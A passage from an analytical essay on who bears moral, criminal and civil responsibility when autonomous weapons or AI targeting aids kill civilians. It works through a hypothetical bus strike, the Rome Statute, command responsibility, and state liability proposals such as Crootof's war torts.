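Blame is only one of the things people can want after a wrongful death. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) therefore divides the problem into four gaps. The table gives the paper's civilian example of each gap and a possible equivalent in the bus case.

| Gap | What is missing | Civilian example | Bus case |
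|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | An avoidable crash with an automated car that no individual could predict or prevent | Operator, tester and developer all have a good excuse |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | A doctor cannot explain an AI-assisted diagnosis to a patient | The operator cannot explain why the munition attacked a bus |
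| Public accountability | An official explanation to citizens | A government bases decisions on a private company's AI | The ministry refers questions to the manufacturer, which keeps its code secret |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and are able to act on it | Engineers or managers consider only the technical benefits | Nobody asks for trials with buses |

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that large bureaucracies and companies produced responsibility gaps long before machines could learn. When many people each contribute a little to a harm, it may be impossible to blame any of them for the whole. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and it describes the bus case better than the idea of a machine with its own values does. AI adds more participants and makes some steps harder to explain. The gaps also affect one another, since people who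 expect to escape blame have less reason to take care.

Danaher had earlier described a retribution gap. After a wrongful killing, people want someone guilty punished, but a machine is not a fitting target and the people around it may not deserve punishment. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite his warning that this can make people want a scapegoat. In a military unit, that might well be the nearest operator. This gap depends on what people feel, so it could remain even after proof that nobody was to blame.

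### The reply that commanders accept a known risk

Several critics reject Sparrow's claim that the commander is not responsible. In *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) use his comparison with child soldiers to argue the opposite. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, abducted children and armed them. Simpson and Müller think it obvious that he and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings that followed, however independently the children acted. Giving a dangerous task to someone who is not fully competent to do it is negligence, as when an adult lets a learner drive alone. Simpson and Müller accept that there can be a gap when two ten-year-olds commit a murder that their parents could not have foreseen, but those parents had not armed their sons and sent them out to fight.

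A defender of Sparrow could reply that this works only when the decision to deploy was itself wrong. Suppose tests show that a weapon is more accurate than trained soldiers, and a careful commander uses it exactly as the testers advised. The commander has not been negligent and is nothing like Kony, but the weapon may still destroy a bus.

Simpson and Müller answer with an idea from engineering, the tolerance level, which is how reliable a system ought to be given its costs, its benefits and who bears the risk. A bridge might have to carry vehicles of up to 5 tons. If someone drives a 7-ton truck across and it collapses, the driver is responsible. If the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if the bridge falls in a flood so rare that designing for it would have wasted money, there may be nobody to blame. For some products,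 nobody can judge a single failure in isolation. If one patient hallucinates after taking a malaria drug, whether the drug is acceptable depends on how many other patients do. In the same way, a single strike on a bus would not show that the munition was too unreliable to use.

Simpson and Müller also separate responsibility from blame. The drug company is responsible for the hallucinations because it sells something it knows can cause serious harm, but it need not have done anything blameworthy. They accept that autonomous weapons can create a blameworthiness gap of this kind, and argue that the weapons are permissible if they distribute risk fairly and public authorities regulate them. Much of the disagreement is therefore about Sparrow's first premise. The reply succeeds if a just war only requires someone to be responsible for imposing the risk, but a gap remains if the relatives are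 owed a person who is to blame for this particular death. The second demand seems too strong, since often no one is to blame in that sense for a death caused by ordinary artillery either.

Other critics also focus on the people in charge. Johannes Himmelreich has argued that commanders have enough control over whether such weapons cause harm, and that a superior can be responsible by virtue of being in command. Schieman writes in a preprint that people who send lethal robots to war will, in an obvious sense, bear responsibility for what the robots do. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's argument as resting on an incoherent idea. The difficulty is apparent in his halfway category, in which a machine decides enough to excuse its commander but not enough to be responsible itself. Sparrow's defender can point again to children, who do seem to occupy such a position, but Kony's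 case shows that this does not always excuse the adults.

### Sharing or assigning responsibility

Other critics mostly don't dispute Sparrow's account of individuals but question his search for a single culprit. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that distributing responsibility across the military chain of command solves the problem. In the bus case, the operator would be responsible for the map area, the commander for choosing the weapon and the officials for approving it. Sparrow's defenders can object that each of these people may have done their job properly, in which case no one is guilty even when their contributions are considered together.

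*Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2022), from the Stockdale Center at the United States Naval Academy, avoids this objection by redefining responsibility. On its account, a person is responsible if a fair institution assigned them responsibility beforehand. The institution can assign different consequences to different people. A manufacturer might have to compensate the victims, while the commander's career suffers and someone else faces criminal charges. To find a fair arrangement, the institution's designers should imagine that they do not know which position they will hold. If they could be either the young lieutenant with the launch button or an executive, they would reject a system that shielded the executives or let the lieutenant off entirely.

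The article gives a practical reason for looking beyond the battlefield. Its author has seen simulations that defence consultants use to test tactics and that indirectly influence which equipment the military buys. The simulations included no civilians. An officer who later has to protect civilians with that equipment must deal with the results of a choice that he or she did not make.

This approach denies that responsibility always depends on individual control and knowledge. It works well for compensation and career penalties, which institutions already assign partly by position. It works less well for prison, since most people think criminal punishment requires personal guilt, and the law usually requires a guilty state of mind. Another problem is that real armies write their rules knowing who will benefit from them.

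Other proposals also separate accountability from personal fault. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) summarises Daniel Tigard's proposal for a forward-looking, corrective responsibility. In the bus case, this could require the ministry to withdraw the munition and retrain its software even if nobody deserved blame for the first mistake. Under a proposal for "imputed accountability", a person or organisation would have to answer for a violation that it did not itself commit, so that somebody was accountable for every unlawful killing. Its supporters argue that individual responsibility, technical investigation and political oversight each fail too often. These ideas could close an accountability gap, but Sparrow's defender can reply that the responsibility gap remains. Imputed accountability could also produce the scapegoats that Danaher warned of, unless it falls on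 those who had the power to prevent the harm. Its supporters admit that states are unlikely to create a credible mechanism soon.

### The Accountability Horizon theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga claim to have gone further than the philosophers and proved that accountability is sometimes impossible. They describe a group of people and AI agents who influence one another, and divide responsibility for each type of outcome into shares. A legitimate division must follow four rules:

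1. Only those who causally affected the outcome get a share.
2. Nobody's share exceeds the probability with which he or she could foresee the outcome.
3. At least one share is large enough to matter.
4. The shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies only if the group contains a feedback loop of at least one person and one machine, where each member responds to what the others do. Each machine gets an autonomy score from 0 to 1, which is how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, multiplied by how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let *a* be the lowest score in the loop and *n* the number of members in the smallest such loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member can foresee the result with a probability above 1 − *a*. The second rule then limits the total of all shares to *n*(1 − *a*). When *a* exceeds 1 − 1/*n*, this total is below 1 and the fourth rule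 cannot be satisfied. In a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.67. If *a* is 0.7, each member can take at most 0.3, and at least a tenth of the responsibility is left over.

The arithmetic is correct, but the rules are open to question. Suppose a man loads one chamber of a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at a stranger, who dies. He foresaw the death with a probability of one in six, so the second rule limits his share to a sixth. The fourth rule requires a full share, and nobody else can take the rest. So the rules fail even for a lone gunman with no AI involved, though almost everyone would call him fully responsible. Responsibility does not seem to be a fixed quantity that people divide, since two people who push a car off a cliff together can each be fully to blame.

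The limit on foresight is also doubtful. A commander may be unable to predict a machine's next choice but still know that it attacks the wrong vehicle nine times in ten. An inequality in the paper's appendix accounts for such base rates, but the final formula does not. The theorem also allows machines to hold shares of responsibility, which Sparrow's argument rules out. If only people could hold shares, a loop with a single operator would fail at any autonomy score above zero.

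The theorem often does not apply to a military hierarchy. The munition without a radio link receives an order and sends nothing back, so there is no loop. In the second version of the bus case, the model produces a summary and a person reviews it, and the theorem explicitly exempts such one-way review. The Pentagon's agents could form a loop if they revised their options in response to a commander's reactions before the commander decided. Even then, the proof works only if there is an outcome that nobody outside the loop can affect. In an army, a superior can usually cancel the strike, and officials have decided which software the unit may use.

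The mathematics also assumes that the feedback settles into a single stable pattern, which is hard to guarantee in battle. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 computer-generated groups, but they acknowledge that this checks the model's consistency and does not show that it describes real organisations. They also find that the impossibility result no longer holds if a group as a whole can be responsible. The theorem is most useful as a warning about fast feedback between people and software, and it does not prove that nobody can answer for a military strike.

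### Whether generative AI changes the argument

Generative AI at first seems to strengthen the claim that nobody knows enough to be responsible. In *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025) describe a similar problem in civilian software, where developers cannot see how a model reaches its conclusions and users cannot fully control what it does. They borrow the term "proxy gap" for cases in which a model acts for a user who has only partial knowledge and control of its actions. In the bus case, neither the analyst nor the developer could have predicted that the model would omit the notice about the bus service.

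But everyone involved could have known that language models leave things out and make things up. Ignorance is a weak excuse for someone who has good reason to suspect that a source is unreliable and can check it. The comparison with artillery may even count against the people who use the model, because gunners know roughly how widely their shells scatter, but if Boulanin is right, nobody has a comparable figure for a language model. Someone who relies on a tool with an unknown error rate when deciding to kill takes a greater moral risk than someone who knows the rate and has judged it acceptable.

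A general warning that "AI can make mistakes", however, gives a commander little help in deciding which of forty summaries to doubt. A commander with two minutes to decide may have no chance to open any of the files, and so could have a real excuse. The officials who introduced the model, set the pace of work and decided how much checking was possible had months to consider the danger. They knew about it or could have found out, and they controlled whether to accept it. The known unreliability of generative AI therefore probably weakens the argument for a responsibility gap, but it also moves much of the responsibility from the person who approves the strike to these officials.

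The argument would be stronger for a weapon that used a generative model to form its own plans, as Boulanin imagines. Such a weapon would be closer to Sparrow's aircraft because it might pursue an intermediate goal that nobody had given it. But it could do so without having values of its own in Sparrow's sense, and its commander would still have chosen to launch a weapon known to behave this way. To excuse the commander, a defender of the gap would have to show that the launch was reasonable despite that knowledge.

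## Criminal liability of operators and commanders

A commander can deserve blame for launching an unreliable weapon without having committed a war crime, because a conviction also requires a particular state of mind (mens rea). In both versions of the bus case, the verdict depends almost entirely on state of mind, since it is clear that the passengers were civilians and that the strike killed them.

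### Attacking civilians and disproportionate attack

Most discussions start from the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court in The Hague. To convict someone of attacking civilians, the prosecution must prove that the accused directed an attack, that its target was a civilian population or individual civilians taking no direct part in the fighting, and that the accused intended them to be the target. A parallel crime covers attacks on civilian property, such as the bus. The attack must also be part of an armed conflict that the accused knew about, which is rarely in doubt. The crime consists in aiming at civilians, so a deliberate shot that misses them is enough.

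A person who attacks a military target commits the crime of disproportionate attack if they launch the attack knowing that it would cause incidental harm to civilians that is clearly excessive in relation to the concrete and direct overall military advantage anticipated. The ordinary proportionality rule contains neither "clearly" nor "overall", so an attack can break the rule without being a crime. The statute lists this crime only for wars between states, not for civil wars.

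Prosecutors can sometimes prove what an attacker knew even when software helped plan the strike. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, recount press reports of an Israeli strike in late 2023 on Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander. An experimental AI tool analysed his phone calls and estimated where he was. The military approved the strike despite internal warnings that killing him would mean destroying several apartment buildings, and more than 125 civilians died. Scharf and Bazzy present this as a case of AI complicating accountability, but on the reported facts it looks more like the opposite, because the warnings came from people rather than the tool and a prosecutor could use them to prove knowledge. The prosecutor would still have to show that the deaths were clearly excessive given Biari's military importance.

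### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

Article 30 of the statute requires intent and knowledge for every crime that does not have its own mental element. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. They have knowledge if they are aware that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will occur in that way. The court's judges have mostly read "will occur" as virtual certainty. Under that reading, a commander who only thinks that the munition might hit a bus does not meet the test.

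The requirement may be stricter still for attacks on civilians. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (AWS stands for autonomous weapon systems), interprets such war crimes as requiring direct intent, meaning that the accused wanted to hit civilians. On that reading, even near certainty that civilians would be hit would not be enough.

Other courts have used a wider standard that includes recklessness, the conscious taking of an unjustified risk. In 2003 the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, over a campaign of sniping and shelling against civilians. The trial judges held that a reckless attack on civilians counted as wilful, but a negligent one did not. Heller, a law professor who advises the International Criminal Court's prosecutor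 on war crimes, writes more cautiously that recklessness sometimes suffices under customary international law, the unwritten law that binds states generally (2023).

The standard therefore depends on which court hears the case. The United States, Russia and Israel have not joined the International Criminal Court, although the court can try their nationals for crimes committed in a member state such as Ukraine. A trial in a national or military court is often more likely, and the accused's own army may run it.

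### The munition and the bus

The table applies these standards to the first version of the bus case, in which the munition mistakes the bus for a troop carrier. The facts differ only in what the commander wanted and knew.

| State of mind | The commander | International Criminal Court | A court that accepts recklessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Wants to kill the passengers and sends the munition to the bus route | Guilty | Guilty |
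| Knowledge | Wants to hit armour, but is practically certain that the munition will hit a bus | Disputed for attacking civilians; possibly guilty of a disproportionate attack | Guilty |
| Recklessness | Knows that the software confuses buses with troop carriers and that buses use the road, and takes the chance | Probably not guilty | Guilty, if the risk was unjustified |
| Negligence | Never reads the test report that describes the confusion | Not guilty | Not guilty |

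Carelessness alone is never enough for these crimes. Heller gives the example of a soldier who attacks a Red Cross ambulance because he mistakes it for an enemy tank. Even if the mistake was grossly negligent, the soldier is not guilty, because he does not intend or know that he is attacking an ambulance and is not consciously taking that risk. The same applies to an operator who entered the map area he was given and had no reason to expect a bus. Some national military codes punish carelessness, for instance as dereliction of duty under American military law, but the sentence is much lighter and the stigma much weaker than for a war crime.

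In the case of knowledge, the charge depends on what counts as the "attack". If it is the launch of the munition against armour, the passengers' deaths are incidental harm, and the charge would be disproportionate attack. If it is the dive onto the bus, the bus was the object of the attack, and the charge would be attacking civilians, but it is unclear who directed that attack, since no person chose the bus. Bo cites the legal scholar Paola Gaeta for the same doubt about whether a strike caused by a software failure is the commander's act.

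In the opening section's invented example, a third of the munition's attacks would hit civilian vehicles. A commander who knew this would not be practically certain that a single launch would kill civilians, so each launch would be reckless at most. But with ten launches under the same conditions, the chance of at least one such hit is 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or about 98 per cent. A prosecutor might treat the ten launches as one attack and argue that the commander knew civilians would die. The defence could reply that every general in a long war is practically certain that some shells will kill civilians, and that this does not make them all criminals. The prosecution's argument seems stronger if the commander ordered all ten launches together, but the prosecution would still have to prove that the expected deaths were clearly excessive.

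A case is easier to prove when the weapon has failed before. Heller refers to the "predictable unpredictability" of autonomous weapons, and argues that an operator could hardly plead ignorance if he kept using a weapon he knew had behaved unpredictably, especially if its behaviour had violated the law of armed conflict. A commander whose weapon destroys a bus for the first time may therefore go free, but he could be reckless if it destroys a third after he has received reports of the other two. Armies therefore have some reason to circulate reports of such failures, although individual officers have some reason not to read them, since that knowledge could make them liable.

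### Command responsibility

Commanders can also be guilty because of crimes that their subordinates commit. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the prosecution of a military commander must prove five things:

1. Forces under the commander committed a crime that the court can try.
2. The commander had effective control over them, meaning the real ability to prevent or punish what they did.
3. The crime resulted from the commander's failure to control them properly.
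4. The commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing the crime or were about to.
5. The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crime, or to report it for investigation.

Command responsibility appeals to people who want to close the accountability gap because its "should have known" standard covers negligence. Suppose the operator had been deliberately using the munition to attack buses, and the commander had ignored complaints about it. The operator would have committed a crime that the commander should have known about. As Heller points out, nobody disputes that Article 28 would then apply, just as it would if the operator had used a rifle.

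Under Article 28, a commander can be liable for careless supervision only if subordinates commit crimes. If the operator made an honest mistake, no subordinate committed a crime, so the prosecution of the commander fails at the first element, even if the commander was careless. Treating the munition as the subordinate does not help, because software cannot form criminal intent.

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with a clinic at Harvard Law School, is the best-known statement of this argument. It argues that these weapons, which did not yet exist, could do things that would be crimes if a person did them intentionally, with no one criminally responsible. A court could not convict the machine, because it has no intentions. Operators and commanders would be directly guilty only in rare cases, when they specifically intended to misuse the weapon and were able to. Programmers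 and manufacturers might not have foreseen what it did. Command responsibility would never apply, because the machine commits no crime.

Human Rights Watch finds further obstacles to holding a commander liable, even if the weapon's act could count as a crime. The commander might lack the technical knowledge to anticipate a particular unlawful act. Even a commander who expected it might be unable to stop it, because communications had failed, the weapon acted too fast or only specialists could reprogram it. The organisation concludes that states should ban such weapons.

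These further obstacles are less serious than the lack of a crime. A commander who cannot stop a munition in flight can still decide not to launch it, and can stop using the rest after one bad strike. Both are reasonable measures of the kind Article 28 requires. Human Rights Watch also overstates the gap by giving little weight to knowledge and recklessness as grounds for direct guilt. It is right, however, that existing law does not cover a commander who should have known that a weapon was dangerous but did not.

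Others apply command responsibility anyway. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Gerald Mako writes that the doctrine presupposes effective control over subordinates and fails when applied to autonomous weapons. He later calls it a key mechanism, which would make commanders liable if they knew or should have known that a system was likely to misidentify civilians and did nothing. That rule might be sensible, but it would be a new crime of careless deployment, and Mako is probably wrong that states could adopt it without a new treaty.

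### Heller and Bo on human error

Heller accepts that autonomous weapons will sometimes kill civilians without anyone being guilty, but he does not see this as an objection to the weapons, because the same thing happens when people fight without them. A bombardier is not guilty if an unexpected wind carries his bombs into a neighbourhood. A soldier who fires a missile at an ammunition depot, believing that only a few civilians are there, is not guilty if dozens more arrive while it is in the air. A drone operator is not guilty if he kills mourners at a funeral because he mistakes them for Taliban fighters. Heller would judge autonomous weapons by whether they make such errors more often than soldiers do, and he complains that critics look only at the machines' limits.

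Heller also thinks the problem of many hands can help a prosecutor. In his example, a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated the weapon did not know that it couldn't tell the uniforms apart, but the programmer who tested it did. Heller would convict the programmer of aiding and abetting, so there would be no accountability gap.

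Heller's argument seems too quick, because aiding and abetting normally requires a crime for the accused to assist, and the officer in his example has committed none. The Rome Statute also requires an aider to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, whereas the programmer may only have wanted to meet a deadline. A prosecutor could instead argue that the programmer committed the crime through an innocent officer, which the statute allows, but would have to prove that the programmer had the intent and knowledge required for the crime itself. Heller's example works best in a court that accepts recklessness as a sufficient mental state and has broader rules on assistance.

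Bo agrees that deaths from targeting mistakes already go largely unpunished, but she does not accept that this is inevitable. She blames a legal framework that mainly criminalises intended harm, a lack of political will, and a belief that some mistakes are bound to happen. She quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how an air strike can kill civilians while everyone involved feels blameless. In their account, the targeting specialist thinks the commander demanded an unrealistic casualty estimate, while the commander thinks the estimate was good information. Bo expects AI to make this worse by adding more stages and people to the process.

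Her main objection is that nobody can cleanly separate human errors from machine errors. People label the training images and choose the target profiles, and the software's output then shapes what other people decide. She mentions "forced errors", which are human mistakes that earlier parts of the system made inevitable. There are also few statistics on how often soldiers misidentify targets, and states have not agreed on how many machine mistakes are too many. She fears that courts will blame whoever was closest to the incident. After some airliner crashes, investigators still focused on the pilot even though automated systems had taken over much of the control.

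She wants courts and lawmakers to rethink each part of the crime. She expects more cases about omissions, because people who supervise software will more often be at fault for failing to intervene than for attacking. She also expects the mental element to shift from direct intent towards knowledge and risk, and arguments about causation to depend largely on foreseeability. These are necessarily forecasts, since she knew of no prosecution for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or another AI targeting system.

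Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, answers that the comparison is empirical and that biased data and unrealistic tests are problems with soldiers too. An army cannot safely expose recruits to a realistic fear of death, but it can run software through far more simulated battles than any recruit could take part in. He thinks excessive trust in a machine matters only when its recommendations are inaccurate, and that when they are accurate, the person who overrules them is more likely to be the problem. His reply covers five topics but not the accountability gap, so he does not answer Bo's point that the existing gap could be narrowed for both soldiers and machines.

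Heller is right that a gap that also exists without autonomous weapons is a poor reason to ban only those weapons. But comparing error rates can hide an increase in unpunished deaths. In an invented example, soldiers hit the wrong target in 2 per cent of 100 attacks, and a machine does so in 1 per cent of 1,000. The machine has half the error rate but makes ten mistakes instead of two. Comparing error rates also treats each mistake as separate, though a flaw in one version of the software is present in every weapon that runs it. If, as Heller says, the burden of proof is on the state that wants to use the weapon, the missing statistics that Bo complains about should count against using it.

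### Digital subordinates and digital co-perpetrators

Scharf and Bazzy try to close the gap without a new treaty. They write about decision-support systems, particularly Israel's Gospel and Lavender, rather than autonomous weapons. They argue that a person who approves targets under pressure may have little real control, so the search for legal responsibility should extend further up and down the chain.

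Scharf and Bazzy first propose treating the software as a "digital subordinate". Commanders traditionally have to train subordinates, intervene when they are about to break the law, and discipline them afterwards. For software, training would become design, testing and correction, and intervention would mean monitoring the system and being able to override it. Since nobody can discipline software, commanders would instead have to look for the people at fault. The "should have known" standard would apply, and commanders would have to seek out information about the system instead of accepting its recommendations blindly. Scharf and Bazzy would also count developers, operators and procurement officers as commanders in effect, because these people influence which targets the system produces.

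Scharf and Bazzy also propose treating the software as a "digital co-perpetrator" and the people behind it as accessories. They draw on the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese rebel leader whom the International Criminal Court convicted in 2014 over an attack on the village of Bogoro. Prosecutors had charged him as a principal, but the judges convicted him as an accessory because he had knowingly made a significant contribution to a group's crimes, partly by supplying weapons. By analogy, a person who deployed a system with known or reasonably foreseeable risks could be an accessory to the resulting war crimes. Scharf and Bazzy argue that this would remove the incentive to stay ignorant of how a system works.

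Scharf and Bazzy reject strict liability, under which a prosecutor would not have to prove a guilty state of mind. Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake had defended it using an extended form of joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine from the Yugoslavia tribunal that holds members of a criminal group responsible for foreseeable crimes by other members. Scharf and Bazzy reply that the doctrine still requires foreseeability, that critics call it guilt by association, and that a tribunal in Cambodia refused to apply it. New rules would also require states to negotiate a treaty, and they might weaken the Geneva Conventions in the process.

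Scharf and Bazzy's own proposals have similar problems. Command responsibility requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and calling software a subordinate does not make it capable of committing one. A developer who left the company two years ago can hardly have effective control over a strike today. Katanga knew that the group of fighters he helped intended to commit crimes, but a targeting system has no intentions. The "reasonably foreseeable" standard is also close to the one that Scharf and Bazzy criticise in joint criminal enterprise. They call all this judicial adaptation, but the Rome Statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy and requires them to resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused.

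The Katanga judgment could still help when the group consists of people. If senior officers knowingly ran a programme of disproportionate strikes, an official who knew of their plan and supplied the targeting software might well be an accessory. But a prosecutor could argue this without describing the software as a perpetrator.

### One summary and one strike

In the second version of the bus case, the commander approved a strike on a vehicle that a language model's summary described as a confirmed troop carrier, so a person clearly directed the attack. But a commander who honestly believed the summary did not intend to hit civilians, so neither crime fits under Article 30. Scharf and Bazzy suggest that the issue in such cases is whether relying on faulty AI output is a reasonable mistake of fact. Reasonableness would matter under a negligence standard, but on Heller's account an honest mistake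 is a defence even if it was unreasonable.

The prosecution has a stronger case in a court that accepts recklessness. The commander knew, as everyone who uses these models should, that they sometimes invent facts. Someone who consciously takes a risk can be reckless without knowing on which occasion it will lead to disaster. A hunter who fires into a bush on a popular footpath is reckless even if he has no particular reason to think that a walker is behind it today. The commander could see that the picture was blurred and still did not open the file, despite the duty to verify targets. If nobody had measured the model's error rate, the commander also had no basis for thinking the risk was small enough to take.

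The defence would answer that knowing in general that a source can be wrong is not enough for recklessness. Every commander knows that informants lie and analysts misread photographs, so if that knowledge were enough, every strike on the wrong target would be reckless, however honest the mistake. The commander must have been aware of a serious risk in this strike, and the summary gave no sign of one, because the model had left out the classifier's middling score. The army had also approved the software for this work, which gave the commander some reason to trust it. A commander who trusted the summary so completely that the possibility of error never came to mind was not consciously taking a risk. It is uncomfortable that this defence works best for the people who think least about their tools, but it follows from a standard that depends on what the accused was thinking.

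The defence probably has the better argument if the prosecution can prove only general knowledge. Evidence much weaker than a warning about this bus could change the result. For example, the commander might have seen the same model write "confirmed" twice that week on files that contained no confirmation, or an analyst might have said that the summary looked too neat. The time available also matters. If the commander had an hour to spare and a translator in the next room, approving the strike on a four-sentence summary and a blurred picture would begin to look like a choice not to find out, but the same risk might be justified with two minutes left and armour about to cross the bridge. A court should also be wary of convicting the commander simply for having signed the approval, which is the mistake Bo expects from the aviation cases.

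The officials who introduced the model may have known more about the risk, though less about any one strike. Suppose trials had shown that one summary in 200 omitted a fact that should have stopped an attack. An official who approved the model for 2,000 strikes could expect about ten such errors and would be practically certain of at least one. But the official did not launch any of the attacks, and human analysts might have made twenty such errors. To prove recklessness, a prosecutor would probably need evidence that the official chose to use the model despite something like a trial report showing that it did worse than the analysts it replaced.

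## Liability of states and companies

Even if no court can convict anyone over the bus, the passengers' families may have a claim against the state that attacked it or the companies that supplied the software. Neither claim requires proof that a particular person intended a crime. The main obstacles are rules that keep lawsuits about war out of court, and these rules protect governments better than their suppliers.

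### How a state becomes responsible

The general rules come from the International Law Commission, a group of legal experts that the United Nations General Assembly elects. Its 2001 articles on state responsibility are not a treaty, but courts and governments accept most of them as existing law. Under the articles, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. Conduct is attributable to a state when the law counts it as the state's own.

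Attributing conduct to a state is the easy part of establishing its responsibility. Armed forces are an organ of the state, so whatever soldiers do in that role counts as the state's conduct, even if they disobey orders. That includes launching an autonomous munition, and the state cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the software, just as it could not by blaming a faulty fuse. Victims' families also don't need to work out which soldier or official was at fault. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states and cannot try individuals, held Uganda responsible in 2005 for killings and looting by its troops in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In 2022 it ordered Uganda to pay $325 million, including $225 million for harm to people.

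The breach is harder to prove, because an attack can kill civilians without breaking a rule. The law requires only feasible precautions, so if the ministry had tested the munition on buses and the commander had checked the timetable, the state might have complied with the law and still killed the passengers. Lawyers also disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake violates the rule of distinction. Some judge the attack by what the weapon hit, while many military lawyers judge it by what the attackers reasonably believed.

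On the second view, carelessness matters again, but the families can combine the failures of everyone involved. A tester who skipped the trials with buses and a commander who was in a hurry may each have done too little wrong to face a criminal charge. Together, their failures could show that the armed forces did not do everything feasible to verify the target.

The families' claim against the state is stronger in the second version of the bus case, where the commander relied on a language model's summary that left out the notice about the bus service. A criminal court would have to ask what the commander knew, so the omission gives the commander an excuse. It does not excuse the state, because a court hearing the families' claim could ask what the state's forces could have checked, and the notice was in their own file.

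### What stands in the families' way

The passengers' government would have to take their claim to the International Court of Justice, but in a civil war the same government may have attacked the bus. Unless both states have accepted the court's general jurisdiction, the claim has to rest on a treaty. In July 1988 the American warship Vincennes, which carried the computerised Aegis air defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing all 290 people on board. Iran had a basis for suing because both countries had joined aviation treaties that refer disputes to the court, but no similar treaty covers attacks on buses. The two countries settled in 1996, and the United States paid the families $61.8 million without admitting liability.

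If families sue a foreign state in their own country's courts over what its forces did in a war, the courts would normally have to dismiss the claim because the state is immune. In 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting victims of Nazi crimes sue in Italian courts, even though Germany admitted the crimes.

The attacking state's courts may not help either. In the United States, the Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for many kinds of negligence. But the act preserves the government's immunity for officials' discretionary choices, such as the design of a helicopter, and for the military's combatant activities in wartime, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026). Another exception covers harm suffered in a foreign country. A strike on a bus abroad could fall under all three exceptions.

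Some countries are more open to such claims. In 2022 a district court in The Hague held the Dutch state liable for bombing a walled compound in Afghanistan in 2007, because the government had not adequately explained why it considered the compound a military target. Requiring the state to justify a strike also helps with the problem of secrecy. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) notes that classification and limited access to operational information already make targeting mistakes hard to investigate. This secrecy protects the state when families have to prove the mistake, but a state that has to justify the strike loses if it withholds its files.

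Governments sometimes pay victims' families voluntarily. After an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, seven of them children, the Pentagon offered the relatives condolence payments. An Air Force review found no violation of law, and the Pentagon punished nobody. Such payments can reach a family much faster than a court judgment. But the government admits no liability and decides who gets how much, and the families do not learn what went wrong. In December 2019, Congress authorized the Pentagon to spend up to $3 million a year on these payments.

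### Crootof's war torts

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, argues in *War Torts* (2016) that states that use effective but unpredictable weapons should pay for the serious violations of the law of armed conflict that result, however careful they were. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. Crootof imagines an autonomous weapon that sinks a cruise ship or shoots down a passenger jet although nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. She thinks criminal law is unsuited to such cases because its purpose is to condemn moral wrongs. Her model is the industrial revolution, when new machines injured many people whom nobody had meant to hurt, and courts developed modern tort law in response.

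In a 2022 article, also called *War Torts*, she extended the idea to all weapons and to lawful attacks, so that a state would owe compensation for civilians it killed by accident even if it had broken no rule.

Liability without fault gives a ministry more to gain from better software. In the opening section's invented example, the munition would attack about ten civilian vehicles a day. Suppose compensation is $2 million per vehicle. A ministry liable only for carelessness would pay nothing once it had done the usual tests. Under Crootof's rule, it would keep paying about $20 million a day, so halving the errors would save it about $10 million a day. It would also have a reason to keep the munition off busy roads.

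States have accepted liability without fault before. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches a space object is liable for damage the object causes on the ground. When a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite broke up over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union eventually paid 3 million. The comparison with weapons is limited, though, because satellites rarely hit anyone and aren't launched to destroy things.

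One objection applies only to the 2016 proposal. If a state had to pay for accidents with autonomous weapons but not with artillery, a commander might choose artillery even where the autonomous weapon would kill fewer people. The 2022 proposal avoids this problem by covering all weapons. It also covers the second version of the bus case, which the 2016 proposal would not cover because a person approved the strike.

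Another objection is that a fixed price would let rich states treat dead civilians as a business expense. This seems weak while attackers usually pay either nothing or whatever they choose to offer, provided that criminal law still applies. A more serious worry is that an enemy could move its vehicles closer to civilians to increase what the attacker owes, while an armed group with no treasury would pay nothing for its own attacks. Payment would also not satisfy Sparrow's demand for a person who is responsible for the deaths.

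The biggest difficulty is political, because governments have kept their immunity for unlawful attacks and so are unlikely to volunteer to pay for lawful ones. A national fund with published rules might be more realistic than a treaty, although the state that caused the harm would run it.

### Claims against the manufacturer

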